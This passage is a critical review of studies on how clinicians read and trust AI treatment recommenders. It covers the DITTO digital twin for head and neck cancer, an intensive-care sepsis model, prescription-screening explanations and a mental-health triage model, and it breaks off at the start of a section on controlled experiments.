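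Tardini and colleagues trained the models on 402 patients and tested them on another 134. They estimated that following the simulated physician would raise survival by 3.73 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.75 to 8.96. In a group of 134, that is five more survivors, with an interval from one fewer to twelve more. They also predicted that one fewer patient would have swallowing problems. Both figures are predictions from a simulation trained on the same hospital's records. If those records make a treatment look better than it is, the simulation will probably overstate the benefit when the simulated physician chooses it.

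### The simulated patient and the two simulated physicians

DITTO uses the same cohort. Wentzel and colleagues report 526 patients in the main text but 536 in the appendix, and the larger number matches the earlier study and the appendix's breakdown by treatment. All the patients had radiation at MD Anderson and either died or had at least four years of follow-up. The team trained the models on 389 patients and kept 147 for evaluation.

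The main text describes MD Anderson's patients as roughly 70% male and 85% white, but the cohort is less varied. Tardini and colleagues report that 88% of the 536 patients were men and only 16 were Black.

The simulated patient is a chain of models. After each decision about chemotherapy, one set of models predicts how the main tumor and the affected lymph nodes respond, from complete disappearance to further growth, and whether the patient suffers side effects severe enough to limit the dose. Those predictions become inputs to the next decision. Once treatment ends, other models predict whether the patient will need a feeding tube or suffer aspiration within six months. They also predict survival, control of the cancer in the neck region, and freedom from distant spread over five years. The network draws a survival curve by blending six standard-shaped curves in proportions that depend on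 the patient.

The two simulated physicians are the imitation model, which copies MD Anderson's doctors, and the optimal model, which learned to choose the sequence of treatments with the lowest score on this formula:

$$L = w_{\text{tox}}\sum_{z} w_z\,P(z) + w_s\sum_{o}\frac{w_o}{\tilde{T}(o)}$$

The first sum adds up the predicted probabilities of bad outcomes $z$, such as needing a feeding tube. The second covers events $o$ that can happen at any time, such as death or the return of the cancer, and $\tilde{T}(o)$ is the predicted median time until the event. The weights $w$ set how much each outcome counts.

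Dividing by time makes a doubling of survival count for less when the patient already has longer to live. If a treatment would double a patient's median survival from two years to four, $1/\tilde{T}$ falls from 0.5 to 0.25, but doubling it from ten years to twenty lowers the figure only from 0.1 to 0.05. Side effects therefore tend to decide the recommendation for patients whom the simulation expects to live a long time. That may suit some of them, but an oncologist who sees only the word "optimal" would not know that side effects had so much influence.

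The team built both simulated physicians because users disagreed about whether they wanted to see the best choice or the choice a doctor would make. Most preferred the imitation model, even though an oncologist can't use it to learn whether her colleagues' usual choice is a good one. The interface shows one simulated physician at a time, so she has to switch between them to see whether they disagree. It always shows a second recommendation beside that physician's, given as the percentage of the most similar past patients who received the treatment.

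### What the oncologists changed

The team followed activity-centered design, in which designers break the users' work into activities and tasks and then build for those tasks. Wentzel and colleagues justify the choice with a survey of design studies, in which interdisciplinary projects succeeded 63% of the time with this method and 25% with human-centered design. The figures come from a 2017 paper by Marai, one of DITTO's designers. The projects may also have differed in ways other than their design method.

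Interviews with three research oncologists produced the first requirements. The team then met weekly for several months and tried out several prototypes in parallel. Such collaboration usually makes some of the users part of the team. In the doctoral dissertation *Visual Computing Design for Explainable, Spatially-aware Machine Learning*, Wentzel (2025) credits two co-authors of the DITTO paper, Attia and Fuller, with the initial interviews.

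Eleven more physicians from MD Anderson's head and neck group attended a workshop. Several knew the data, but none had taken part in the design. They watched a demonstration, tried the system online and discussed it with the researchers.

Physicians in the workshop could not reliably read a histogram that showed how far each patient in the cohort was from the rest. The histogram was meant to help an oncologist see whether the model had learned from patients like hers, but some physicians assumed that a position in the middle was best, and others the left. They also saw little use in looking at the whole cohort. The team replaced the histogram with a percentile and the thumbs-up or thumbs-down symbol, with the cutoff at the 75th percentile.

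The symbol is quicker to read, but clinicians could misread it too. A thumbs-up beside "80% for chemotherapy" looks like approval of chemotherapy, when it means only that the patient is fairly typical. Wentzel and colleagues don't report testing how clinicians interpreted it.

Early prototypes predicted fixed outcomes, such as survival at four years, and showed them as bars. Clinicians explained that they were used to reasoning about risk over time, so the team added new survival models to produce curves. At the workshop, physicians said that most users would want these curves and the survival figures at two and five years, with their uncertainty. The team put them in the center of the screen and moved the other outcomes to a table that users can open. The team chose a table over bars partly because earlier research had found that people reading exact values are less prone to confirmation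 bias, the tendency to see what one already believes.

The team also made smaller changes to fit the system to clinicians' habits. One prototype hid the patient's details in a drawer at the side of the screen, and physicians asked to keep them visible. Oncologists tend to think of age and smoking in ranges, so the team offered buttons for ranges as well as boxes for exact numbers. Some clinicians wanted to show the results to patients, so the team scaled the survival charts from zero to keep small differences from looking frightening. The system also had to respond within five seconds, and in tests it took 3.6 to 4.5 seconds.

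### How DITTO tries to encourage skepticism

During the collaboration, the designers noticed that some clinicians trusted their own experience over any model, while others accepted the model's output even when it made no sense. The designers give no counts, so it is unclear how common either attitude was. Clinicians also said they wanted "honesty" about how confident the model was.

DITTO's main response is to show two predictions side by side. The survival chart has purple curves from the simulated patient and green curves from similar patients, each with and without the treatment. The uncertainty band, thumb symbol and waterfall chart are further cues.

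The waterfall chart starts from an invented patient with the lowest possible tumor stage and the most common sex, race and tumor site. Clinicians found this the most intuitive starting point. In this cohort, the baseline patient is a white man with very mild disease, so the bars measure how far a real patient differs from him, and any bar for race shows the effect of not being white.

Wentzel and colleagues draw three lessons from the study. Designers should build on charts that clinicians already know, because unfamiliar ones such as the histogram worked less well with wider audiences. They should allow for differences in how much information clinicians want, since some had no interest in the view of similar patients while others called it their favorite. And they should offer several models and cues, because without them clinicians tended to trust a model completely or not at all.

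Following the advice to use familiar charts could easily lead oncologists to trust a prediction as much as they trust trial results. They know survival curves from clinical trials, where the curve summarizes what happened to real patients. DITTO's purple curve has the same form, but a network predicts it for someone who hasn't been treated yet. Nobody tested for this effect, and the green curves next to the purple one may counteract it.

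Giving clinicians only what they want can also conflict with giving them reasons to doubt. After many users called the similar-patient view a secondary concern, the team hid it by default. An oncologist still sees the green curves and the similar patients' treatment rate, but she has to open a tab to check whether those patients resemble hers. Wentzel and colleagues recognize the trade-off, and they decided against showing a single prediction even though many users might prefer it.

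### A patient whose race changed the recommendation

The team tried DITTO on two past patients in Zoom sessions with a data-mining researcher and a head and neck clinician who had nine years of experience. The designers picked the patients. The clinician preferred to use the imitation model.

One patient was African American and had a large, irregularly placed tumor. DITTO recommended concurrent chemotherapy, which the patient's doctors had also chosen and all the most similar patients had received. On the waterfall chart, the most prominent characteristics were spread to the lymph nodes, race, the grade of the tumor (how abnormal its cells looked) and its size. Most of this fitted clinical reasoning, but race alone had added 33 percentage points to the chance of chemotherapy.

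The survival chart raised another doubt. The system had made a confident prediction of 89% survival for this patient, but only 40% of similar patients had lived two years. None of the similar patients who had chemotherapy survived five years, and those who did not have it did better. In the similar-patient view, the group found that the chemotherapy patients had larger, higher-grade tumors, which could explain their worse survival, but the group couldn't tell whether race also contributed.

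They then changed the patient's race to white and left everything else the same. The recommendation switched to 73% against chemotherapy, and the newly selected similar patients had much better survival. When the clinician tried the optimal model, changing the patient's race shifted the recommendation by less than one percentage point, and the model recommended against chemotherapy. It predicted that chemotherapy would raise the risk of needing a feeding tube by 5.9 percentage points and the risk of aspiration by 3.6, with no clear gain in tumor control.

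This is good evidence that the displays can reveal when a model depends on something it shouldn't use. The waterfall chart suggested this dependence, and changing one input confirmed it. An oncologist who saw only a recommendation for chemotherapy, and similar patients who all matched that recommendation, would have had no reason to look further.

But the discovery didn't settle how to treat the patient. The size of the tumor could justify chemotherapy whatever the patient's race, and the optimal model's recommendation against it was no more reliable than its estimates of side effects. The agreement with the patient's doctors is little evidence that the recommendation was right, because the model was trained to copy those doctors. The session ended with a valuable discussion about bias, but no one could say whether the original recommendation was wrong.

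The 33 points are hard to interpret because the records include at most 16 Black patients. The network could have picked up the circumstances of a few patients or learned a real difference in how doctors treated Black patients, and the chart would look the same in both cases.

Wentzel and colleagues warn that a user who trusts the system too much could take such a bar as a medical reason to treat Black patients differently. They expect the optimal model to contradict the imitation model in these cases, because it learns from predicted outcomes instead of doctors' choices. It did so here, but may not be a reliable safeguard. If Black patients in the records did worse because their treatment started late, for example, a model of outcomes could learn that pattern too.

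### A patient on whom the recommendations disagreed

The designers chose the other patient because DITTO's two recommendations conflicted. The imitation model recommended against concurrent chemotherapy, but all of the most similar patients had received it. The patient had an early-stage tumor and had smoked little, and the clinician confirmed that most such patients wouldn't need chemotherapy. The simulation predicted a high chance of survival with or without it.

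To find out why the similar patients had been treated, the group compared those who had chemotherapy with those who hadn't. The comparison included untreated patients because DITTO bases its recommendation on only the closest patients but compares outcomes across a larger group. The untreated patients had more advanced disease and smoked more, and fewer of them survived. The clinician would expect the reverse, since doctors usually give chemotherapy to patients with worse disease.

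The group suggested that the explanation might be individual doctors' preferences, or facts in a patient's notes that were not in the model, such as having only one kidney. A missing kidney could well be why a patient with advanced cancer went without chemotherapy. In that case, the survival gap between the two groups would be very weak evidence of what chemotherapy does.

The clinician then tested the model's reasoning by changing the data to describe a sicker patient. When the patient had cancer in a lower group of neck nodes and a history of heavy smoking, the recommendation changed to chemotherapy, at 52%. Guidelines treat both characteristics as reasons for chemotherapy, so the change was in the right direction. But 52% is close to an even split, so a clinician who reads it as a recommendation for chemotherapy gives it too much weight.

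Here the clinician relied mostly on the similar-patient view, which DITTO hides by default. She opened it during a session meant for exploring the system. In a busy clinic, an oncologist might see the two recommendations disagree, find that the model's advice matched her own view, and not look further. The thumb symbol, which a clinician had requested as a guide to when to trust the model, plays no part in the published account of either patient.

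### How accurate the models were

The appendix gives accuracy and the area under the curve (AUC) for most predictions. Accuracy is the share of correct answers. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the event than to one who didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Accuracy can be high just because one answer is much more common, so the last column shows the accuracy of always giving the more common answer in the whole cohort.

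| Prediction | AUC | Accuracy | Always giving the common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors gave induction chemotherapy | 0.79 | 88% | 64% |
| Doctors gave concurrent chemotherapy | 0.93 | 78% | 76% |
| Doctors performed neck dissection | 0.90 | 81% | 79% |
| Patient needed a feeding tube | 0.68 | 80% | 82% |
| Patient had aspiration after treatment | 0.77 | 80% | 82% |
| Patient survived, at one to four years | 0.52 to 0.64 | not given | 85% at four years |

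The imitation model ranks patients well by how likely doctors were to treat them, but its yes-or-no predictions for concurrent chemotherapy are barely more accurate than always predicting yes. The predictions of patient outcomes are much weaker. For survival, the AUC was 0.52 at one year, 0.63 at two, 0.64 at three and 0.60 at four. For distant spread at one year, it was 0.42, which is worse than chance but unreliable because few patients have distant spread that early.

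The survival figures are uncertain too. If the 147 evaluation patients died at the same rate as the whole cohort, about 22 had died by four years. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the AUC of 0.60 would then be roughly 0.47 to 0.73, so we can't rule out that the model ranks patients no better than chance.

Wentzel and colleagues also report F1 scores of 0.94 to 0.99 for survival, much higher than the modest AUCs. F1 combines the proportion of predicted survivors who did survive with the proportion of actual survivors the model identified. Because most patients survive, a model that predicted survival for everyone would score about 0.92 at four years. Wentzel and colleagues attribute the gap between F1 and AUC to the rarity of deaths and incomplete follow-up.

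These results cast doubt on the most prominent chart in DITTO. Clinicians asked for survival curves and the team put them in the center, but the models behind them are among the weakest in the system. The 89% prediction for the patient with the large tumor may be an example. It is close to the whole cohort's four-year survival rate of 85%, as if the size of the tumor had made little difference. The narrow interval around the prediction didn't indicate that it might be unreliable.

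The optimal model depends on the same simulation. Its AUC for concurrent chemotherapy is 0.97, the highest in the appendix, but this measures how well the model reproduces the choice that the simulation scored best, not whether patients would benefit. MD Anderson's doctors gave concurrent chemotherapy to about 76% of the cohort, while the optimal choice included it in only 10.8% of cases. The model usually recommended induction chemotherapy followed by radiation alone, although doctors normally give chemotherapy during radiation and reserve induction for cancers that have spread widely.

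The patient records suggest one reason. Forty-five patients had induction chemotherapy and then radiation alone, with no neck dissection. About 87% of them survived, compared with 75% of the 223 who had only concurrent chemotherapy with their radiation. The 45 were also half as likely to need a feeding tube. A model could easily learn that induction followed by radiation alone was the better treatment.

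But doctors seem to have left out further chemotherapy when the first round had worked. Induction chemotherapy had already made the main tumor disappear in 67% of these patients, compared with 34% of the 100 patients who went on to have concurrent chemotherapy without neck surgery. The simulation accounts for the tumor's response in only four broad categories, and it predicted the response after induction correctly just 40% of the time. Wentzel and colleagues likewise blame confounding and a lack of detail about patients' health. They add that the model doesn't account for how severe each side effect was, which clinicians told them is important.

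An optimal model's recommendation isn't necessarily wrong when it differs from standard practice, since such models are built to find better treatments. But with outcome predictions this weak, an oncologist should treat the difference as a reason to investigate.

### What the study measured, and what came next

The evidence supports the claim that a clinician working alongside researchers could use DITTO's displays to find suspicious behavior in the model. Wentzel and colleagues go further and conclude that DITTO is an effective tool for treatment planning. They gathered opinions through an interview based on a standard usability questionnaire, and physicians called the system "amazing" and "really attractive". They did not measure trust or reliance. They also did not record what the clinician would have done before seeing the advice, so we cannot know whether DITTO changed or improved any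 decision.

The evaluation was also not fully independent of the project. Wentzel's dissertation credits Attia with feedback on the case studies as well as with the early interviews. This is normal for a design study, because people who know a system well can suggest better improvements. But it makes the sessions weak evidence of how an oncologist who had never met the designers would behave, especially with the many patients for whom nothing looks odd.

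The authors acknowledge that DITTO has to predict 19 outcomes and treatment responses using data from fewer than 600 patients at one hospital, with little diversity among them, and that it covers only cancer of the oropharynx. They also note that some of the clinicians who took part may have been unusually good at reading charts and keen on information. In the dissertation, Wentzel adds that offering several kinds of explanation can make a display too complex to manage, and leaves full experimental tests of the design to others.

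According to the dissertation, DITTO is being deployed to gather long-term feedback from clinicians, but it is unclear how far this has gone. In MD Anderson's *How digital twins are shaping the future of cancer care*, Caroline Chung, who co-directs the hospital's data-science institute, describes digital twins in general as "not yet ready for use in the clinic".

Other researchers see similar obstacles. *Digital Twins for Targeted Therapy in Head and Neck Cancer*, a review that covers DITTO, finds no comprehensive model that combines many types of data and keeps up with changes in the patient. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Twin Paradigm in Head and Neck Cancer*, note that a patient's anatomy shifts during treatment, which a useful twin would have to track. DITTO, however, updates its picture of the patient only between decisions.

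*Lessons from the Development and Deployment of an Interactive Oncological Risk Estimator* (2025), by Nipu, van Dijk and colleagues, some of whom designed DITTO, describes a public dashboard that places head and neck cancer patients in risk groups. The researchers went back to clinicians for feedback a year after launch. EVL, the University of Illinois Chicago laboratory that hosts the dashboard, reports that many clinicians on several continents use it. But the dashboard only estimates risk, so its widespread use is no evidence about whether clinicians would follow DITTO's treatment recommendations when they are right and reject them when they are wrong.

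## Interviews, co-design and think-aloud studies: how clinicians read the displays

DITTO's designers observed one clinician working through two patient cases that the designers had chosen. In think-aloud studies, other researchers have shown treatment displays to larger groups of clinicians and asked them to say what they were thinking as they decided. The recordings show how clinicians read a chart and what makes them follow or reject the advice beside it. Some researchers also interview clinicians afterward, or hold co-design sessions in which clinicians sketch the displays they would like to have.

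### A sepsis model in intensive care

Sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs, is the leading cause of death in American hospitals. Clinicians treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but vary widely in how they use these treatments.

Sivaraman and colleagues built displays for a well-known model called the AI Clinician, which they retrained on the records of 18,143 patients. Every four hours, the model uses a patient's vital signs and laboratory results to assign the patient to one of 750 groups. It has an estimated value for each of 25 treatments in each group, and it recommends the treatment with the highest value. The treatments combine five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor. Nobody had yet tested the model in a clinical setting, and critics had complained that its advice often differed from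 what clinicians thought best.

The 24 participants worked in intensive care at one American hospital system. Fifteen were attending physicians, the most senior group, and the rest were doctors in specialist training or advanced practice providers such as nurse practitioners. Each made decisions about four patient cases taken from real records. For fluids and for vasopressors, they could start or increase the treatment, reduce or stop it, or leave it unchanged.

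The order of patients was random, but every participant saw the displays in the same order. Participants had no AI advice for their first patient. For the second, they read a recommendation in plain text. For the third, they also saw a feature-attribution chart with five patient characteristics. For the fourth, a bar chart ranked five treatments by the model's score, and colors showed how often clinicians had chosen each one for similar patients.

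On seven-point scales, participants rated the AI 0.83 points more useful with the feature chart than with text alone, and rated the AI's effect on their confidence 1.08 points more positive. But they chose the same treatment as the model about 42% of the time whichever display they saw, compared with 33% when they saw no advice.

Each percentage comes from 24 decisions, so the gap between 33% and 42% is two decisions. The 95% interval around 42% runs from roughly 24% to 61%. A study would need about 390 decisions with each display to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 42% to 52%. The explanations may therefore have had a moderate effect on agreement that Sivaraman and colleagues were unlikely to detect.

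The fixed order makes the ratings hard to interpret too. Everyone saw the feature chart the second time they used the AI, so they may have rated it more useful simply because they were getting used to the system. Participants also rated cases with the ranked treatments 1.08 points harder than cases without AI. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that the explanations made clinicians consider more factors, which is plausible and matches what some participants described. But the AI-free case always came first and the ranked treatments always came with the last case, so the order may also explain the difference.

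### What the choice of cases hides

Sivaraman and colleagues deliberately looked for moments when the model's advice differed from what clinicians had most often done for patients in the same group. This is a sensible way to study conflict, but it means 42% is not an estimate of how often clinicians would agree with the model on an ordinary shift.

The cases were also less discordant than planned. For two of the four patients, the model's advice matched the choice of most attending physicians who decided without AI.

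| Patient | Model's advice | Decision of the clinician who treated the patient | Choice of most attending physicians without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 76 | Same fluids, more vasopressor | More fluids, same vasopressor | More fluids, same vasopressor |
| Woman, 39 | More fluids, more vasopressor | More fluids, same vasopressor | More fluids, same vasopressor |
| Man, 74 | More fluids, less vasopressor | More fluids, less vasopressor | More fluids, less vasopressor |
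| Woman, 63 | More fluids, same vasopressor | Same fluids, more vasopressor | More fluids, same vasopressor |

Participants agreed with the attending majority in 63% of decisions without AI and 50% of decisions with it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison is also partly circular. Fifteen of the 24 decisions made without AI came from the same attending physicians whose answers defined the majority, so agreement was bound to be higher there. The difference is therefore weak evidence that the advice pulled participants away from normal practice.

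None of these figures shows whether the advice improved care. Sivaraman and colleagues had no outside standard for which recommendations were correct, so a clinician who rejected the model's advice could have been under-relying on it or catching an error. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, an experiment on choosing antidepressants, had such a standard because five experts determined the correct recommendations.

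### Ignoring, negotiating and deferring

Participants did not always simply accept or reject the model's advice. With AI, they departed from the attending majority in 36 decisions, but only six matched the model completely. In the other 30, they chose something that neither the majority nor the model had chosen. Sivaraman and colleagues went back to the recordings and sorted the participants into four groups.

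Seven clinicians ignored the AI. Nothing they said suggested that it had changed any of their 21 decisions, and in three decisions they didn't mention it at all. Most had settled on a treatment early and then criticized the recommendation based on that choice. Some were still less sure of themselves afterwards. One said the advice had made them think about vasopressors, when normally "I would've just given the fluid bolus and not thought about it."

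Twelve clinicians negotiated, meaning they accepted some parts of a recommendation but not others. In 14 of their 36 decisions, they accepted the advice on either fluids or vasopressors, but not both. They also disputed the dose, or agreed with the treatment but delayed it. One would give the small dose of norepinephrine that the model recommended only if fluids had failed after a couple of hours.

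These clinicians deferred to the AI more readily when the patient seemed stable. One would have tried fluids first but accepted vasopressors instead because "it's a coin toss anyway." On average, this group rated the AI's usefulness at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 2.8 among the other clinicians.

Three clinicians either followed the whole recommendation or overrode it, depending on how certain they felt. They deferred to the AI in three of nine cases. The other two clinicians accepted at least part of the advice every time, and one of them said "the data looked pretty good." Both were attending physicians, so there was no sign here that only junior staff defer, though two people are too few to tell us much about seniority.

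Sivaraman and colleagues regard negotiation as the closest of the four to appropriate reliance, because these clinicians saw several reasonable options and could override advice for a specific reason. One problem with this view is that the model scores fluids and vasopressors as a combination. A clinician who takes its advice on fluids but drops the vasopressor has chosen a different one of the 25 treatments, which the model may have scored poorly. The chart of ranked treatments could help her notice this if the combination she prefers is among the five it shows.

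Even the clinicians who negotiated tended to bring a fixed level of trust or skepticism to the AI and rarely adjusted it for the type of patient. This is the more worrying observation for trust calibration, because they weighed the parts of a recommendation without judging whether the model was likely to be reliable for the patient in front of them.

### Why clinicians rejected the advice

The most common objection was that clinicians could get information at the bedside that the model didn't have. Eleven participants said they would want more information, for example from raising the patient's legs to see whether blood pressure responded to fluid, or from an ultrasound. One pointed out that it was unfair to expect an algorithm to match a prediction based on data it never had. Bedside information is a good reason to override a model, but participants couldn't examine the patients in the study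 either, so some rejected advice because of information they had not seen.

Other objections exposed faults in the model's design. The developers had sorted past doses into levels that each held roughly the same number of doses, and since most patients receive little fluid in any given four hours, the levels came out very low. The third level was 75 mL over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her." Guidelines suggest about 30 mL per kilogram of body weight at the start of treatment, or 2.1 liters for a 70 kg patient. Several clinicians also refused to commit to a risky treatment for four hours when they would normally check the patient after one or two.

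Eight participants expected the model to follow the guidelines, which recommend fluids first and vasopressors if blood pressure stays low. "We never jump straight to vasopressors," one said. But some evidence suggests that starting vasopressors early can help, and a model that only repeated the guidelines would add little. Five participants judged the model's advice by their own habits instead. They assumed the model had learned from clinicians less skilled than they were, so they could dismiss its advice even when it reflected common practice.

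The feature chart did little to settle these disputes, and the way Sivaraman and colleagues computed it helps explain why. For each of the 750 groups, they trained a separate model to predict which patients belonged to it, and the chart showed that model's Shapley values. It therefore showed why the patient was in her group, but not why the group should get a particular treatment. One clinician asked why low blood urea nitrogen, a laboratory value linked to kidney function, "would lead to starting fluids and not vasopressors." The chart didn't include that information, and the clinician went against the AI. Another had assumed that the advice depended on central venous pressure, didn't see it on the chart, and spent extra effort guessing the basis for the recommendation.

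The ranked treatments were closer to the decision clinicians were trying to make. One participant wanted to restart vasopressors, saw that very few clinicians had done so for similar patients, and switched to fluids. Others distrusted the same information, worrying that it would steer novices toward common mistakes, and one was "highly suspect of what other people do." Showing usual practice can correct careless choices, but it will also discourage good choices that are unusual.

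Participants wanted proof that the model helped patients before they would trust it, but they disagreed about what would count as proof. Some asked for a randomized trial. One would have been convinced by a model that matched the participant's own decisions 95% of the time. Such a model could save work but would copy any mistakes the clinician regularly made. Sivaraman and colleagues describe trials as a chicken-and-egg problem, because clinicians won't follow the model until a trial supports it, and a trial can't show a benefit if clinicians don't follow the model.

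### Skipped and misused explanations in cancer prescribing

Intensive-care clinicians read the charts closely enough to dispute them. In contrast, when Naiseh and colleagues watched 16 doctors and pharmacists from British oncology departments for *Explainable recommendation* (2021), many made decisions without reading the explanations properly.

The participants' task was to screen prescriptions, which means checking that a prescription suits its purpose and the patient's history. A mock-up of an AI system advised them to confirm or reject each one. Everyone worked through ten cases, with correct and incorrect advice as judged by an outside medical expert. The explanations fell into five classes:

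- Local explanations gave the reasons for one recommendation, for example as feature attributions.
- Global explanations described the model's general logic.
- Counterfactual explanations described a change that would reverse the recommendation, such as fewer years of smoking.
- Example-based explanations presented similar patients.
- Confidence explanations gave the probability that the recommendation was correct.

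Some participants skipped explanations because they weren't curious or didn't expect to learn anything new. Others found them long, repetitive or unrelated to clinical work, or felt that reading them got in the way of the task. One participant later couldn't remember a global explanation she had skipped while making a decision. Another skipped two explanations but still remembered their general point.

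Participants who read the explanations did not always use them well. Some misunderstood them and drew the wrong conclusion. Others looked only for details that supported their first impression, and some thought they understood the AI better than they did. Some also stopped paying attention as the explanations became familiar. "I think this is similar to the previous explanation," one said. This inattention is a particular danger with a tool that clinicians use every day, because an explanation that reveals a mistake may look much like earlier ones.

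A few participants doubted the explanations themselves, and one wondered whether an experienced pharmacist had checked them. Naiseh and colleagues count this mistrust as a way of misapplying an explanation, which seems too broad. The participants were using a mock-up that sometimes gave wrong advice, so asking who had validated it was healthy skepticism.

The researchers counted a behavior as an error in trust calibration only if it occurred with all five classes of explanation. This keeps the list of errors from depending on one badly designed chart, but designers can't use the list to learn which class clinicians are most likely to skip or misread.

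### What clinicians asked for

Eight other doctors and pharmacists joined two online co-design sessions. They heard about the errors, tried the mock-up and sketched their own versions. Many wanted a short summary with details underneath, so that they could read more only when a case needed it. They also wanted related characteristics grouped, for example with a single value for a patient's whole smoking history.

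Participants asked for several features that would have made the advice easier to check. One wanted to set how similar past patients had to be for the system to show them. Another wanted to leave out patients from before 2010, because treatment and lifestyles had changed since then. Others asked for the date of each example, a label showing that a medical expert had validated the explanation, and a warning when information was missing from the patient's record. A clinician can act on such a warning by looking for the missing information.

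Other requests could hide a problem. Two participants wanted the global explanation to show only characteristics with at least a 15% influence on the model. If three measures of kidney function each had a 10% influence, for example, the display would omit all three, although together they would account for 30%. Grouping them first would avoid this. Another participant wanted to exclude the patient's age from future explanations. If the model then gave age far too much weight for some patient, that clinician could not see it.

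Naiseh and colleagues recognize that letting clinicians customize explanations could bias their trust, so they recommend some features that users are less likely to request, such as steps that slow the decision down. They also suggest showing the explanation before the recommendation and telling clinicians that several experts used the explanation to judge the advice. They admit that if the message about experts is badly worded, it could simply encourage people to follow the AI.

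Wysocki and colleagues' work on a decision tool for cancer patients with COVID-19 suggests a similar mix of benefits and drawbacks. According to the summary in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, explanations helped clinicians make sense of ambiguous cases and supported less experienced staff. They also took extra effort to use, and they could encourage confirmation bias, or over-reliance if clinicians didn't know the tool's limitations.

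### When two explanations disagree

Attribution methods can disagree, so a clinician could see two conflicting explanations of one prediction. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) asked seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care what they would think of such a conflict.

The interviews used a model that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient is likely to deteriorate. For each of two patients, participants saw two lists of the three main factors behind the prediction. For one patient, the top factor on one list was the vital sign that had set off the hospital's alarm, and the other list left it out. For the other patient, both lists included the vital sign but ranked it differently. The model's prediction was correct for both patients.

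Most participants weren't troubled by the disagreement as long as the alert was accurate. Some pointed out that different evidence often leads clinicians to the same conclusion. Six said that an accurate prediction mattered more to them than an accurate explanation. One nurse said that even if the explanation was poor, it was up to the staff to work out what was going on with the patient.

This is a reasonable way to treat an alert, because clinicians respond by examining the patient whichever list is right, but it may not be reasonable for a treatment recommendation. If one explanation attributes a chemotherapy recommendation to affected lymph nodes and another to the patient's age, an oncologist has different facts to check and may have different grounds for overriding the recommendation. One of the Australian doctors made this distinction, trusting the tool to list the patients to see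 first but not "to tell me what dose of drug to use."

Rahman and colleagues also could not find out whether conflicting explanations would make clinicians suspicious of a wrong prediction, where disagreement might be most useful, because both predictions were right. In DITTO, the conflict between the model's survival prediction and the outcomes of similar patients did prompt a closer look, but those displays disagreed about what would happen to the patient, not just about the reasons.

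Participants also tended to judge an explanation by whether it fitted what they already thought. Twelve of the 14 linked their trust to this agreement, and one doctor preferred a list because "it fits with my ground truth." A clinician who chooses between explanations this way will favor the more plausible one, even if the other describes the model more accurately.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when clinicians first meet a system and become less important with experience. That may well be true, but none of the participants had used AI-driven decision support in their work, so they were predicting how their trust would develop.

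### Trust that grows out of agreement

*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (2025) shows in detail how clinicians' agreement with a model turned into trust. Five psychologists at a Danish online clinic, more than half of its screening team, tried a model that uses patients' questionnaires to recommend one of four treatments, for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia.

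The system ran each prediction 100 times with dropout and drew the results as violin plots, which are thickest at the probabilities the model returned most often. Participants kept confusing the words "confidence" and "uncertainty", which the researchers had defined for them, but they read the plots well. One looked for the "big round shape" and checked where it sat on the scale. Another said that if the shapes for different treatments overlapped too much, the team should review the case.

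The familiar-looking charts caused more trouble. A bar chart showed questionnaire totals on one axis, although some questionnaires have a much higher maximum score than others. A participant warned that a patient's score could look much worse on one questionnaire than another just because its scale was longer.

The explanations were most clearly useful in the case of an invented patient who feared bridges and heights. His questionnaire totals were all low, so several psychologists struggled to choose a treatment. The explanation showed that the model had relied mainly on one answer, in which he reported a phobia. "Oh, didn't see that," one participant said. This fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification, since the psychologist could check the answer on the form in seconds.

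Participants also trusted the model more when they agreed with it, and one of them saw the weakness in this: "who knows if I'm wrong and this is wrong as well." The worry is justified because this model, like DITTO's imitation model, had learned from clinicians' own choices. These clinicians were psychologists at the same clinic, so the model would tend to repeat the team's mistakes.

Participants still set sensible limits on their trust. They wanted evidence of the model's accuracy, which the researchers had not provided. They were also uneasy that it couldn't process patients' free-text answers, which might reveal a risk of suicide. Some would let it refer clear cases for an interview but not reject anyone. A wrong rejection could leave a patient without treatment, a greater harm than an hour spent on an unnecessary interview.

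### Whether explanations helped clinicians catch wrong advice

Much of the research on explanations measures only their effect on trust. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, found ten studies that measured this effect in clinicians. Five reported an increase, three found no significant effect, and two found that the effect depended on the explanation.

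One of the ten, a follow-up by Naiseh and colleagues titled *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration* (2023), did examine correct and incorrect advice separately. Forty-one medical practitioners judged chemotherapy prescriptions with the help of an AI system, whose advice came with no explanation or with a local, global, counterfactual or example-based one.

Participants found the example-based and counterfactual explanations easier to understand than the others. But according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, explanations in general made them more inclined to accept the AI's advice and did not help them recognize when it was wrong. In interviews, several said they would be reluctant to use such a tool because some explanations were so hard to follow. According to *Clinicians' Voice* (2024), participants also wanted more guidance on interpreting the explanations, as well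 as facts about the model as a whole, such as what data it had learned from and how recent it was.

The think-aloud sessions suggest how an explanation can raise acceptance without improving judgment. A clinician who skips the explanation may still be reassured by its presence, and one who reads it only for support will usually find some. But recordings of a few dozen people can't show how often this happens or how many wrong treatments would result. To measure that, researchers have to compare clinicians who see the explanation with clinicians who don't, on cases where the researchers can tell which advice was wrong. If a hospital only asked its clinicians which display they preferred, it might well choose explanations based on similar patients or counterfactuals, which participants in the follow-up understood best. Its clinicians could then accept more bad advice than they would with no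 explanation.

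## Controlled experiments on treatment choices

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* describes a 2019 experiment that compared right and wrong treatment advice, with and without explanations. The participants, 220 American clinicians including 195 psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for invented patients. Later experiments tested advice on sepsis drugs, antibiotics, radiation doses and primary care, but each left out part of this comparison.

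### Adding an explanation to the advice

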